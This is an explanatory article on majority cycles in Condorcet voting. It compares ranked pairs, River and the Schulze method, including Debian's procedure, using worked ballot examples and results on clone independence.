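# Majority Cycles in Condorcet Voting: Schulze, Ranked Pairs and the Case for a Revote

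## What a majority cycle is

A Condorcet method elects one candidate by comparing the candidates two at a time. A candidate can be any option on the ballot, whether a person or a proposal. Voters rank the candidates, and the rankings show who would win each two-way contest. A candidate who beats every other candidate wins the election. The method is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician and philosopher who argued for it in the 1780s. Its users today are mostly committees, clubs and private organisations. *Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) cites more than 15,000 polls on one website, the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, but no government election.

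Condorcet also found that sometimes no candidate wins every contest, because majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This is called a majority cycle, and he proposed a rule for resolving it. Some people argue that a fixed rule should pick a winner from the ballots already cast. Others argue that voters who produce a cycle have not yet decided, and should debate and vote again. Cycles appear to be uncommon in real elections, but an organisation that uses a Condorcet method needs to decide how to handle them before one occurs.

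### Three voters and three candidates

A ranked ballot is a list of candidates from most to least preferred. Some organisations let voters rank several candidates equally or leave some out. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) describes a scheme in which omitted candidates are tied with one another and placed below everyone the voter did rank. Complete rankings without ties make the arithmetic easier, because every voter then states a preference between any two candidates.

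The smallest possible cycle needs three voters and three candidates. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, uses these ballots:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | X | Y | Z |
| Second choice | Y | Z | X |
| Third choice | Z | X | Y |

Take the pairs one by one. Voters 1 and 3 rank X above Y, and voter 2 disagrees, so X beats Y by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 rank Y above Z. Voters 2 and 3 rank Z above X. A table of head-to-head counts collects these results, with each cell giving the number of voters who rank the row candidate above the column candidate:

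| | over X | over Y | over Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | – | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | – |

The margin of X over Y is the number of voters who rank X above Y minus the number who rank Y above X, which here is 2 − 1 = 1. X beats Y if this margin is positive, and a Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate. These ballots have no Condorcet winner, because X loses to Z, Z loses to Y, and Y loses to X. In general, a majority cycle is a list of candidates in which each beats the next and the last beats the first.

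Each voter's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only in the totals. This can happen because a different pair of voters forms each majority: voters 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, voters 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and voters 2 and 3 prefer Z to X.

Condorcet called majority cycles "contradictory cases". Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, discovered them independently and in 1876 called the majorities "cyclical". The economist Duncan Black, in a chapter that McLean, McMillan and Monroe (1998) edited under the title *Cyclical Majorities*, kept Dodgson's word because the results involve no logical contradiction. Black was right, since "most voters prefer X to Y", "most voters prefer Y to Z" and "most voters prefer Z to X" can all be true at once. They would contradict one another only if they were the opinions of one person with a consistent ranking.

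### Cycles that matter and cycles that do not

Suppose a fourth candidate, V, joins the race and the same three voters all rank V second. V then beats X, Y and Z by two votes to one each. V is therefore the Condorcet winner, although nobody's first choice, and the loop among the other three doesn't affect who wins. If the voters all rank V third instead, V loses to X, Y and Z, and the loop among those three means there is no Condorcet winner.

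So a cycle can exist alongside a Condorcet winner. But if there is no Condorcet winner and no contest is tied, there must be a cycle. In that case every candidate loses to someone, so from any candidate we can move to one who beats them, then to one who beats that candidate, and so on without end. Because the number of candidates is finite, we must eventually return to one we have already visited. The sequence from the first visit to the second, read backwards, is a majority cycle.

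The Smith set is the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group. Its members are still in contention, while the other candidates, like V in third place, are not. Schulze traces the idea to a 1973 paper by J. H. Smith, and Miller calls it the top cycle set. Such a group always exists, because the whole field qualifies if no smaller group does. There is only one smallest group, because if two groups qualified and neither contained the other, a candidate only in the first would have to both beat and lose to a candidate only in the second.

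If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that candidate. If there is no Condorcet winner and there are no pairwise ties, the set has at least three members, and some loop of victories runs through all of them. Conversely, if a loop of victories runs through every candidate, the Smith set is the whole field, which is useful for checking an example by hand. No smaller group can be the Smith set, because its members would have to beat everyone outside it, and the loop can only re-enter the group where an outsider beats a member.

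Being in the Smith set is only a weak reason to elect a candidate. Miller gives an example with three ballots, XYZV, YZVX and ZVXY. Every voter ranks Z above V, but V beats X by two votes to one, which completes the cycle X over Y, Y over Z, Z over V, V over X. All four candidates, including V, are therefore in the Smith set.

### Why a cycle is not a tie

A cycle differs from a tie, although people often speak of it as one and both leave an organisation in a similar position. A tie means that equal numbers of voters prefer each candidate in a contest, whereas every contest in a cycle may have a clear winner. With complete rankings and an odd number of voters, two candidates cannot tie, but cycles can still occur. A tie can also leave an election without a Condorcet winner when there is no cycle, as when X and Y both beat Z but tie with each other.

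A tie between two candidates is also easy to break, because one voter switching sides is enough. A cycle can be much harder to break. In a 300-voter version of the three-voter example, 100 people cast each of the three ballots, and every contest comes out 200 to 100. Fifty people would have to change their minds about the same pair to bring even one contest level.

That example is a deadlock in one sense, because the three candidates occupy exactly symmetrical positions. If X is renamed Y, Y is renamed Z and Z is renamed X, the collection of ballots stays the same. A rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike therefore cannot choose one of the three except by chance. But the symmetry depends on the groups being equal in size, and few electorates divide so evenly. When the groups differ in size, so do the majorities, and a rule can use those differences to choose a winner.

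### How large the majorities can be

The majorities in a cycle can be large, but in a cycle of k candidates the weakest one can include at most (k − 1)/k of the voters. The cycle has k links, each a majority that prefers one candidate to the next. No voter can agree with every link, because no ranking can put the first candidate above the second, the second above the third, and so on, and also put the last above the first. Each voter therefore agrees with at most k − 1 links, so n voters give the links at most (k − 1) × n votes in total. The average link then has at most (k − 1)/k of the voters, and the weakest link cannot exceed the average.

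The ceiling is two thirds for three candidates, three quarters for four and four fifths for five. An election reaches it when the voters split into k equal groups that rank the candidates in the same circular order, with each group starting from a different candidate, as in the three-voter example. Every voter then disagrees with exactly one link, so every link gets (k − 1)/k of the vote.

Usiskin (1964), in *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox*, stated this bound and then considered the case where voters' opinions of the candidates are statistically independent, so that knowing how much a voter likes X gives no clue to how much that voter likes Y. The bound then drops to about 61.8 per cent for three candidates, two thirds for four and 73.2 per cent for ten, and it never exceeds three quarters however many candidates are in the cycle. Cycles with larger majorities than that require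 opinions of the candidates to depend on each other in a particular way.

Bubboloni and Gori (2015), in *On the reversal bias of the Minimax social choice correspondence*, give the version for whole numbers of voters. With n voters, k candidates can form a loop in which every majority has at least m votes, where m is more than half of n, if and only if m is no greater than (k − 1) × n/k. Two voters can therefore never produce a cycle. Four voters with complete rankings cannot produce one among three candidates, because a majority of four is three and the limit is 2.67, but they can produce one among four candidates, where the limit is three.

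The ceiling applies only to the weakest link. In a three-candidate cycle the majorities could be 90, 59 and 51 per cent, which add up to the full 200 per cent available. The bound does guarantee that in any cycle of three, at least a third of the voters fail to support one of the links. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, showed what this implies for voting rules. Suppose a defeat counts only when at least d of the n voters back it. With T candidates, at least one is certain to be undefeated, whatever the ballots, exactly when d is greater than (T − 1) × n/T. An assembly choosing among three candidates could thus rule out cycles by ignoring every majority of two thirds or less. However, several candidates may then be undefeated, and the assembly must still choose among them.

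### An example with 45 ballots

The three-voter example is too symmetrical to tell one way of handling a cycle from another. Schulze works through a richer one, with 45 voters and five candidates:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | A C B E D |
| 5 | A D E C B |
| 8 | B E D A C |
| 3 | C A B E D |
| 7 | C A E B D |
| 2 | C B A D E |
| 7 | D C E B A |
| 8 | E B A D C |

First choices do not settle much. C has 12 of them, A has 10, B and E have 8 each and D has 7, against the 23 that would make a majority. For the head-to-head contest between A and B, find the lines on which A comes first of the two: the two groups of 5, the group of 3 and the 7 who voted CAEBD. That makes 20, so the other 25 voters prefer B. The same count for all ten pairs gives these majorities, strongest first:

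| Contest | Votes for | Votes against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over D | 33 | 12 | 21 |
| E over D | 31 | 14 | 17 |
| A over D | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| C over B | 29 | 16 | 13 |
| D over C | 28 | 17 | 11 |
| E over B | 27 | 18 | 9 |
| A over C | 26 | 19 | 7 |
| B over A | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| C over E | 24 | 21 | 3 |
| E over A | 23 | 22 | 1 |

No contest is tied and no two majorities are the same size, but there is still no Condorcet winner. E comes closest, beating A, B and D but losing to C by 24 votes to 21. D does worst, beating only C. All five candidates, including D, belong to the Smith set because a loop of victories connects them: A over D (30), D over C (28), C over E (24), E over B (27), B over A (25). The weakest link in this loop has 24 votes, while the maximum possible for a loop of five candidates with 45 voters is 36.

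That cycle contains a smaller one, in which B beats D with 33 votes, D beats C with 28 and C beats B with 29. A voter can agree with at most two of these three results, so 45 voters can contribute at most 90 votes. The three counts add up to exactly 90, so every voter agrees with two of the results. With A and E removed from the ballots, only three rankings remain, CBD (17 voters), BDC (16) and DCB (12). This is the three-voter example with groups of unequal size, and its weakest majority, 28, is close to the maximum possible, 30.

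One of the two loops is much easier to break than the other. At least six voters would have to change their minds about the same pair to reverse any link among B, C and D. But if just two of the seven people who voted DCEBA had put E above C, E would have beaten C by 23 to 22 and become the Condorcet winner. The loop among B, C and D would have remained, but it would not have affected the result. This could be a sign that the ballots come very close to choosing E, or that a little more discussion might have produced a winner without any special rule.

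An organisation with ballots like these can apply a completion rule, which picks a winner from the ballots already cast when there is no Condorcet winner. It can reopen the debate and hold a revote, in which the same electorate votes again on the same question. It can also draw lots or leave the matter undecided.

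## Deciding from the ballots cast: ranked pairs

Supporters of a completion rule think it makes little sense to ask for new ballots before making full use of the old ones, since each voter has already compared all ten pairs of candidates. In the 45-ballot example, every candidate loses to someone, but D loses to B by 33 votes to 12, while E's only defeat is by 24 to 21. Supporters see no reason to treat those two defeats as equal.

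Adopting a rule in advance also keeps the chair from deciding the result. Without one, a chair who knows about the cycle among X, Y and Z can pick the winner by choosing the order of the votes. If the meeting first chooses between X and Y, X wins and then loses to Z. If it starts with Y and Z, Y wins and then loses to X. Even an honest chair would attract suspicion, because anyone who has seen the counts can work out which procedure helps which candidate. The organisation has to settle on a particular rule before the vote, because completion rules sometimes produce different winners, and choosing between them afterwards amounts to choosing between the candidates.

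A completion rule also produces a winner from one vote, with no second campaign and no risk that fewer people turn up next time. The economist Nicolaus Tideman argued that people often vote to settle on one plan of action, and that such a vote has not served its purpose until it has a single winner. In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987), he called a method that declares a tie whenever there is a cycle at the top "only half a voting rule".

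### How ranked pairs works

Tideman's own completion rule is ranked pairs. List the head-to-head victories from the largest margin to the smallest and go down the list. Accept each victory, unless it would close a loop with victories already accepted, in which case skip it. The accepted victories put all the candidates in one order, and the candidate at the top wins. (Victories of equal size need a further rule.)

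The result is always a complete order. For any two candidates, the rule either accepts the victory of one over the other or skips it because a chain of accepted victories already ranks the loser above the winner.

Tideman also describes the procedure as a process of elimination. Five candidates can finish in 120 different orders, and each accepted victory removes the orders that contradict it. If a victory contradicts every order still standing, the rule ignores it. On the 45 ballots this gives:

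| Victory | Votes | Decision | Orders left |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over D | 33–12 | accept | 60 |
| E over D | 31–14 | accept | 40 |
| A over D | 30–15 | accept | 30 |
| C over B | 29–16 | accept | 12 |
| D over C | 28–17 | skip: C over B, B over D | 12 |
| E over B | 27–18 | accept | 8 |
| A over C | 26–19 | accept | 3 |
| B over A | 25–20 | skip: A over C, C over B | 3 |
| C over E | 24–21 | accept | 1 |
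| E over A | 23–22 | skip: A over C, C over E | 1 |

The final order is A, C, E, B, D, so A wins. Late in the count, after the rule accepts A over C, three possible orders remain, and they differ only in whether E comes first, second or third. C's narrow victory over E then puts E third.

In a cycle of three candidates, the rule accepts the two largest victories, because two victories cannot form a cycle, and skips the smallest. The candidate who lost by that smallest margin wins. If only B, C and D had stood, the rule would have skipped D's victory over C and elected C.

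Candidates outside the Smith set never affect the winner. A loop cannot contain both a member of the set and an outsider, because no outsider beats a member. The rule therefore accepts every victory of a member over an outsider, so the winner always comes from the Smith set. If there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate wins.

### Vote splitting and clones

Tideman designed the rule with vote splitting in mind, a problem he had once exploited himself. At 12, he was running for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle and, after a quick calculation, nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte's supporters all preferred Michelle to Tideman, Michelle would have beaten him 23 to 13 without Charlotte in the race.

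Candidates also split the vote in public elections, though not always on purpose. In Oregon's 1934 election for governor, the Democrat Charles Martin won with 116,677 votes. The Republican Joe Dunne had 86,923, and Peter Zimmerman, who had narrowly lost the Republican primary to Dunne and then stood as an independent, had 95,519. Dunne and Zimmerman together had 182,442 votes, but nobody recorded second choices, so we can't be sure that either man would have won alone.

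A group of candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between them. If Michelle's supporters all ranked Charlotte second and Charlotte's all ranked Michelle second, the two girls were clones. A rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether someone from the group wins or whether any particular outsider wins. The removal may still change which clone wins.

Under some rules, such as the Borda count, clones help each other. The Borda count gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked lower on each ballot. Suppose 62 voters prefer P to Q and 38 prefer Q to P, so P wins by 62 points to 38. Q's supporters then nominate a copy of Q, whom everyone ranks just below the original. P's score rises to 124 but Q's rises to 138, so Q wins even though no voter has changed their opinion of P or Q.

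Tideman checked 13 existing rules and found only two independent of clones. One was the method he called half a voting rule. The other was instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and passes those ballots to their next choices. It can reject a Condorcet winner, and it can make a winning candidate lose because a voter ranked that candidate higher. Tideman wanted a rule that had none of these faults and in which a single vote could break any tie.

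The minimax rule, which elects the candidate whose worst defeat is the smallest, works when clones come in pairs, but Tideman found an example with 27 voters and three clones in which it fails. Fifteen voters rank all three clones above a fourth candidate, and the other 12 rank them all below. The clones beat one another in a loop, with margins of 13, 9 and 5, and each beats the fourth candidate by 3. Minimax therefore elects the fourth candidate, who loses to everybody. If any one of the clones withdraws, the loop disappears and another clone wins.

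Ranked pairs avoids this by keeping contests among clones separate from their contests with everyone else. No voter ranks an outsider between two clones, so both clones have the same margin against each outsider, and their victories or defeats come at the same point in the list. In the 27-voter example, the rule skips the victory by 5, accepts the victories over the fourth candidate, and elects a clone. Tideman proved that this works in general when outsiders' contests have different margins. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, fixed a failure that can arise when margins are equal.

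Tideman himself thought that minimax goes wrong only in very unlikely cases, and that most electorates might reasonably prefer it because it is simpler. Perfect clones are also rare in large elections. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, found none in 1,070 Scottish local elections, even though parties there often field several candidates. He did find many pairs of candidates, nearly all from the same party, that at least 80 per cent of voters ranked next to each other.

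The guarantee for perfect clones does not extend to near-clones. Delemazure shows how to construct four-candidate counterexamples for any electorate above a minimum size. In one with 2,026 voters, all but 13 rank P and Q next to each other, and ranked pairs elects P. If P drops out, one of the two outsiders wins, and if Q drops out instead, the other outsider wins. The Schulze method and instant-runoff voting can fail in the same way. Under ranked pairs and the Schulze method, however, such failures require a complicated cycle. When there is a Condorcet winner, or a Smith set of three with no tied contests, at least one of two near-clones can always withdraw under these two rules without changing whether one of the pair wins or, if neither does, which outsider wins. In the real data Delemazure studied, the closer a pair came to being perfect clones, the less often removing a candidate changed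 the result, especially under rules that are independent of perfect clones.

### "Obvious" independence

Independence of clones is less useful if candidates do not believe in it, because they may still withdraw for fear of splitting the vote or being blamed for a defeat. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2022), in *Obvious Independence of Clones*, therefore asked whether someone watching the count could see the property at work.

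Their test requires that the count can be run in rounds, eliminating one candidate at a time. After any round, if an eliminated clone is crossed off the list of eliminated candidates, the remaining list must be one that would also have appeared had that clone never stood. If the whole group of clones has been eliminated, the last one eliminated stands in for the group. Without a further condition, almost any clone-independent rule could pass, because an official could work out the entire result in private and then read out the names from the bottom up. The test therefore also requires that an observer who sees all the working so far, but can do only a few steps of calculation, cannot say with certainty who else will be eliminated.

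Ranked pairs passes because it rules out a candidate as winner as soon as it accepts a victory over that candidate. On the 45 ballots, it rules out D first (B over D), then B (C over B), C (A over C) and finally E (C over E). The Schulze method fails. It compares the strongest chains of victories between every two candidates, and these comparisons have no natural order. If P finishes above Q, a third candidate may still finish above, between or below them. Berker and colleagues proved that no arrangement of the comparisons into rounds would satisfy the test.

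Three years later, some of the same researchers based the idea on an older and stricter condition, composition consistency, in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025). A rule meets this condition if it chooses the best group of clones, treating each group as one candidate, and then chooses the best member of that group by comparing only its members. Under such a rule, a party could put only its name on the ballot and hold its primary after winning, and the same person would take office.

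One of their examples has 15 voters and four candidates, of whom P and Q are clones:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | P Q R S |
| 5 | S Q P R |
| 2 | R S P Q |
| 2 | R S Q P |

P and Q each beat R by 11 to 4, R beats S by 10 to 5, and S beats both P and Q by 9 to 6. P beats Q by 8 to 7. Ranked pairs skips S's victories, accepts P's victory over Q, and elects P. The Schulze method declares a tie between P and Q, even though a majority prefers P to Q and the two have the same results against R and S.

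The 2025 paper describes the earlier definition of "obvious" as identical to composition consistency. This seems inconsistent with the results, because instant-runoff voting passed the 2022 test but fails the 2025 one. Ranked pairs does better than the Schulze method on both tests, but in the later one it needs a particular voter's ranking to break ties. Both results are theorems about procedures, and experiments would be needed to learn whether real candidates would find ranked pairs more reassuring.

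### Is it the best rule?

Some advocates consider ranked pairs the best completion rule, though they accept that cycles are too rare for the choice to make much practical difference. They see the Schulze method as its only serious rival, because most other Condorcet methods fail independence of clones. They prefer ranked pairs to Schulze because they think it is easier to carry out and check, and more informative about the candidates who lose.

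Once the head-to-head counts are public, a voter can check a result on paper, without arithmetic and without repeating the count. Suppose the officials announce the order A, C, E, B, D and a supporter of E proposes E, A, C, B, D. For each order, the voter lists the majorities that agree with it, largest first. The official order gives 33, 31, 30, 29, 27, 26, 24, and the supporter's order gives 33, 31, 30, 29, 27, 26, 23. The order with the larger number at the first place where the lists differ is closer to the ranked pairs result. Here that is the seventh place, where the official order has 24 and the supporter's has 23, so the supporter's order cannot be right.

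The places below first also mean more under ranked pairs. If the winner turns down the post, the candidate in second place wins a recount of the same ballots without the original winner. The rule never accepts a victory over the winner, so no chain of accepted victories between two other candidates can pass through the winner. Removing the winner therefore doesn't change which victories among the other candidates the rule accepts or skips.

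The Schulze method does not guarantee this. Suppose four candidates have these margins: A over D by 16, A over B by 14, B over C by 12, C over A by 10, D over B by 8 and C over D by 6. Both rules elect A, but ranked pairs then places D, B and C in that order, while the Schulze method places B, C and D. If A withdraws, both rules elect D, whom the Schulze method had placed last. This matters to an organisation that fills vacancies from the original ballots. For one that only needs a winner, the case for ranked pairs rests more on how easy the count is to follow.

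### River

River, a newer rule that Jobst Heitzig described on a mailing list in 2004, simplifies the count further. It goes down the same list as ranked pairs, skipping any victory that would close a loop and any victory over a candidate who already has an accepted defeat. *The River Method* (Döring, Brill and Heitzig, 2025) gives the rule a full treatment.

On the 45 ballots, River first accepts B's victory over D, then ignores E's and A's victories over D because D is already beaten. It accepts C over B, skips D over C because that would create a loop, and ignores E over B because B is already beaten. It then accepts A over C, skips B over A, accepts C over E and skips E over A. A is the only candidate without an accepted defeat, so A wins, as under ranked pairs, although the two rules can elect different candidates.

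River accepted only four victories, while ranked pairs accepted seven. River always accepts one fewer victory than there are candidates, and these victories form a tree with the winner at the root. Exactly one chain of victories leads from the winner to each loser. For example, the chain to E is A over C and C over E, and the chain to D is A over C, C over B and B over D. Ranked pairs gives a fuller order of the losers, but with many candidates a diagram of its accepted victories is hard to follow.

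River also resists a kind of manipulation that independence of clones does not cover. Suppose P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, and R's victory over P is the narrowest, so ranked pairs elects P. Someone then nominates S, whom every voter ranks below P. S need not be a clone of P, because some voters may rank other candidates between them. If R beats S and S beats Q, both by more than Q beats R, ranked pairs accepts those two victories. Q's victory over R would close a loop with them, so the rule skips it. It can then accept R's victory over P, so nominating S changes the winner from P to R.

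Under River, P's unanimous victory over S comes first, so R's victory over S no longer counts and P remains the winner. Döring and colleagues proved that adding a candidate whom every voter ranks below some existing one never changes River's result, provided any tie-breaking respects that unanimous preference. They showed that ranked pairs and the Schulze method lack this protection. In *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method*, Döring, Malanowski and Neubert (2025) found that River also has a computational advantage when margins are equal.

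### The majorities that the rule overrules

The most direct objection to ranked pairs is that a victory it skips still reflects the preference of a majority. Of the 45 voters, 25 prefer B to A and 23 prefer E to A, yet the rule elects A. One of the 25 could fairly complain that a method supposedly based on majority rule has ignored a majority.

Any winner would face a complaint of this kind. These ballots have no Condorcet winner, so whichever candidate the organisation elects, a majority will have preferred another particular candidate to the winner.

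Supporters of the rule can also answer each complaint with larger majorities. They can tell the 25 voters who prefer B to A that 26 prefer A to C and 29 prefer C to B. They can tell the 23 who prefer E to A that 26 prefer A to C and 24 prefer C to E. Zavist and Tideman proved that whenever ranked pairs places one candidate above another against the wishes of a majority, a chain of majorities, each at least as large, leads from the higher-placed candidate to the lower. Döring and colleagues call a candidate "immune" if such a chain answers each of the candidate's defeats.

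This is a good answer to the charge that the rule ignores majorities arbitrarily, but it does not show that A is the only reasonable choice. E is also immune, because 31 voters prefer E to D and 28 prefer D to C, while 24 prefer C to E. Different voters make up each majority in a chain, and the chain does not change the preference of the 25 who prefer B to A.

A critic can also ask why ranked pairs protects the largest majorities no matter how many smaller ones it overrules. The order A, C, E, B, D overrules three majorities, with margins of 11, 5 and 1, for a total of 17. The order E, B, A, D, C would overrule only two, with margins of 13 and 3, for a total of 16. Ranked pairs rejects the second order because it overrules C's victory over B, whose margin of 13 is larger than any the first order overrules.

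The choice between these orders depends on how much extra weight a large majority deserves. Suppose an order's penalty is the sum, over every majority it overrules, of the margin raised to some power p. Choosing the order with the lowest penalty gives the Slater rule when p = 0, where only the number of overruled majorities counts, and the Kemeny–Young rule when p = 1, where the margins themselves count. E's order has the lower penalty in both cases, but when p = 2 A's order does, with 147 against 178. As p grows, the largest overruled majority comes to outweigh all the others together, and the best order becomes that of ranked pairs, which *p-orderings* (2025) identifies as the limiting case. Tideman conceded that giving larger majorities such absolute priority might seem inappropriate, but argued that a rule based only on the margins seems to need it to be independent of clones.

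## Deciding from the ballots cast: the Schulze method

Ranked pairs elects A from the 45 ballots, but the minimax rule elects E, whose only defeat is 24 to 21. Minimax appeals to people who want to overrule as few voters as possible, but it can elect a candidate who beats no other, as in the example with 27 voters and three clones.

Schulze describes his method as a slight modification of minimax that removes this fault and several others. He cites simulations with random ballots in which the two rules agreed almost 99 per cent of the time.

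### Comparing candidates by paths

The Schulze method compares two candidates by their victories over other candidates as well as by their own head-to-head contest. A path from X to Y is a chain of victories that starts with X and ends with Y, such as X over V and V over Y. A direct victory is a path with one link. The strength of a path is the size of the smallest victory in it, and if no path leads from X to Y, the strength counts as zero.

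X ranks above Y if the strongest path from X to Y is stronger than the strongest path from Y to X. A candidate wins if no other candidate ranks above them.

In the 45-ballot example, E beats A directly, but with only 23 votes. E also beats D (31 votes), D beats C (28), C beats B (29) and B beats A (25). The weakest link in this path has 25 votes, so the path's strength is 25. No path from E to A is stronger, because the last link must be a victory over A, and only B (25 votes) and E (23) beat A.

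In the other direction, A beats D (30), D beats C (28) and C beats E (24), which gives a path of strength 24. Again nothing stronger is possible, because C is the only candidate who beats E. E therefore ranks above A, by 25 to 24. The strongest paths between all the candidates are:

| | to A | to B | to C | to D | to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from A | – | 28 | 28 | 30 | 24 |
| from B | 25 | – | 28 | 33 | 24 |
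| from C | 25 | 29 | – | 29 | 24 |
| from D | 25 | 28 | 28 | – | 24 |
| from E | 25 | 28 | 28 | 31 | – |

No candidate has a path to E stronger than 24, and E has a path of strength 25 or more to every other candidate, so E wins. The full order is E, A, C, B, D. In the 27-voter example, the fourth candidate beats nobody and therefore has no path to anyone, so one of the clones wins.

### Why ranked pairs elects A and the Schulze method elects E

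The two methods choose different winners, but their orders are similar. Both overrule D's victory over C and B's victory over A. Ranked pairs also overrules E's 23 to 22 victory over A, while the Schulze method overrules C's 24 to 21 victory over E. A's supporters can say that ranked pairs overrules the smaller majority, and E's supporters can answer that nobody beat E with more than 24 votes, whereas B beat A with 25.

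A and E can both answer every direct defeat with a path at least as strong, but the Schulze method also requires a candidate to match indirect paths. E has a path of strength 25 to A through B, because 27 voters prefer E to B and 25 prefer B to A. A has no path to E that strong.

Supporters of ranked pairs can reasonably object that the argument for E relies on B's victory over A, which both rules override because A has a stronger path to B. It seems odd to count that victory in E's favour without letting it place B above A. The defence is that 25 voters preferred B to A, and their preference remains evidence about A even if stronger evidence favours A over B. This is the main disagreement between the two rules, which cannot be resolved from the ballots alone.

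### Why the ranking never forms a loop

The method helps with cycles only because "ranks above" cannot itself form a loop. To see why it cannot, suppose that X ranked above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. Take the strongest paths from X to Y, from Y to Z and from Z to X, and suppose that the path from X to Y has strength 25 and neither of the others is weaker.

The other two paths then have a strength of at least 25. Joined end to end, they lead from Y through Z to X with a strength of at least 25. (If the joined path visits a candidate twice, we can cut out the detour without weakening it.) Y's strongest path to X is therefore at least as strong as X's strongest path to Y, so X does not rank above Y after all. The same argument rules out longer loops.

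Head-to-head victories can form loops because two victories do not combine into a third, whereas two paths always combine into another path.

There is always a winner because the ranking has no loops. Moving repeatedly from one candidate to another who ranks higher must eventually reach a candidate with nobody above them. Schulze also proved that there is only one winner if no two victories are the same size.

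### Calculating the result

Listing every path by hand soon becomes impractical. Even with five candidates, six different paths lead from C to D. The usual procedure, known to programmers as the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, finds the strongest paths without listing them all:

1. Make a table with a cell for each pair of candidates in each direction. In the cell "B to A", enter the number of votes for B if B beats A, and zero otherwise.
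2. Choose one candidate as a go-between, say A. For every two other candidates, such as B and C, find the smaller of the entries "B to A" and "A to C". If it is larger than the entry "B to C", write it there instead.
3. Repeat step 2 with each of the other candidates as the go-between, using the updated table each time.
4. Compare the two entries for each pair. The candidate with the larger entry ranks above the other.

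For example, "B to C" starts at zero because C beats B. With A as the go-between, the entries "B to A" (25) and "A to C" (26) raise it to 25. Later, with D as the go-between, "B to D" (33) and "D to C" (28) raise it to 28, its final value.

One round for each go-between is enough. After A's round, the table contains the strongest paths that pass through nobody except A. After B's round, it contains the strongest paths that pass through nobody except A and B, and so on through the remaining candidates. Schulze warns programmers to keep the go-between in the outermost of the three loops. A program that tries every go-between for one pair before moving to the next pair can miss the strongest path.

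The procedure makes one check for each choice of go-between, starting candidate and finishing candidate. With m candidates, that is m × (m − 1) × (m − 2) checks, or 60 for five candidates and 720 for ten. The time therefore grows roughly with the cube of the number of candidates, so doubling a large field multiplies the time by about eight. For an ordinary election, a computer still finishes almost at once.

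*Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* (Arora, Eppstein and Huynh, 2026) introduces a faster way to identify the winner. The algorithm picks a candidate at random, calculates the strongest paths to and from that candidate, and keeps only the candidates who rank above the one it picked. It repeats this with the remaining candidates until nobody ranks above its latest pick. On the 45 ballots, if it picks C first, it keeps E and A. If it then picks A, only E is left.

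Each round takes time proportional to m², and the average number of rounds grows with the logarithm of m, so the whole calculation takes time proportional to m² log m on average. The previous fastest algorithm, from 2021, took time proportional to m² log⁴ m. Little room for improvement remains, since just reading the table takes time proportional to m². However, the new algorithm does not produce a full ranking, and it does not speed up turning ballots into a table, which is the slower step in a real election. Arora and colleagues suggest it could be useful for computer experiments or for ranking teams in a sports tournament.

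Checking a result is easier than calculating one. Schulze shows that an official can prove that E ranks above A by publishing a path of strength 25 from E to A and a division of the candidates into two groups, with E in one and A, B, C and D in the other. Nobody in A's group beats E with 25 votes or more, so every path from A to E is weaker than 25. Anyone with the head-to-head counts can confirm both the path and the division.

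### Debian's procedure: dropping the weakest defeat

Debian (2022), a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, describes the method differently in its constitution. The count there never mentions the strength of a path. After removing any option that fails to beat a default option such as "none of the above", it proceeds as follows:

1. List all the head-to-head defeats among the remaining options.
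2. Find the leading group. An option belongs to it unless another option has a path to it and it has no path back.
3. If the list contains any defeats between members of the group, drop the weakest one and return to step 2 with the shorter list.
4. When no such defeats are left, the remaining member of the group wins.

The constitution calls the leading group the Schwartz set. It is the same as the Smith set when no contests are tied. If several defeats tie for weakest, step 3 drops them all at once. If several options remain at the end, a designated person chooses among them.

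On the 45 ballots, the procedure drops only two defeats. All five candidates start in the leading group. The procedure first drops the weakest defeat, A's loss to E, in which 23 voters preferred E. The group stays the same because the loop A over D, D over C, C over E, E over B, B over A still connects all five candidates. The next weakest defeat is E's loss to C, in which 24 voters preferred C. Once the procedure drops it, E has no remaining defeats but still has a path to every other candidate, so E is the only member left in the group and wins.

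This gives the same winner as comparing paths because it breaks the weaker of two opposing paths first. A's strongest path to E depended on C's victory over E, with 24 votes. Removing that victory left E's path to A intact, because the weakest link in E's path had 25 votes. A then had no path to E, so it left the group.

Step 3 depends on how the strength of a defeat is measured, which matters when voters leave some options unranked. Debian counts the votes for the winning side, and uses the votes for the losing side only to break ties. By this measure, a defeat by 40 votes to 5 is weaker than one by 60 to 55. Measuring by margin reverses the order, because the first defeat has a margin of 35 votes and the second a margin of 5. Schulze's definition permits either measure, and his proposed rules for organisations use margins. If every voter ranks every candidate without ties, the choice makes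 no difference.

### What the method guarantees

Most of the properties that Schulze proves follow quite directly from the way paths work:

| Property | What it guarantees | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Smith criterion | The winner belongs to the Smith set. | No path leads into the set from outside. |
| Independence of candidates outside the Smith set | Removing such a candidate does not change the winner. | No path between two members passes through an outsider. |
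| Monotonicity | Voters cannot make the winner lose by moving the winner up their ballots and changing nothing else. | Paths from the winner get no weaker, and paths to the winner get no stronger. |
| Pareto | A candidate cannot win if every voter prefers the same rival. | An equally strong path back would require a loop of unanimous preferences. |
| Reversal symmetry | If every voter turns their ballot upside down, the final order turns upside down too. | Every path reverses and keeps its strength. |
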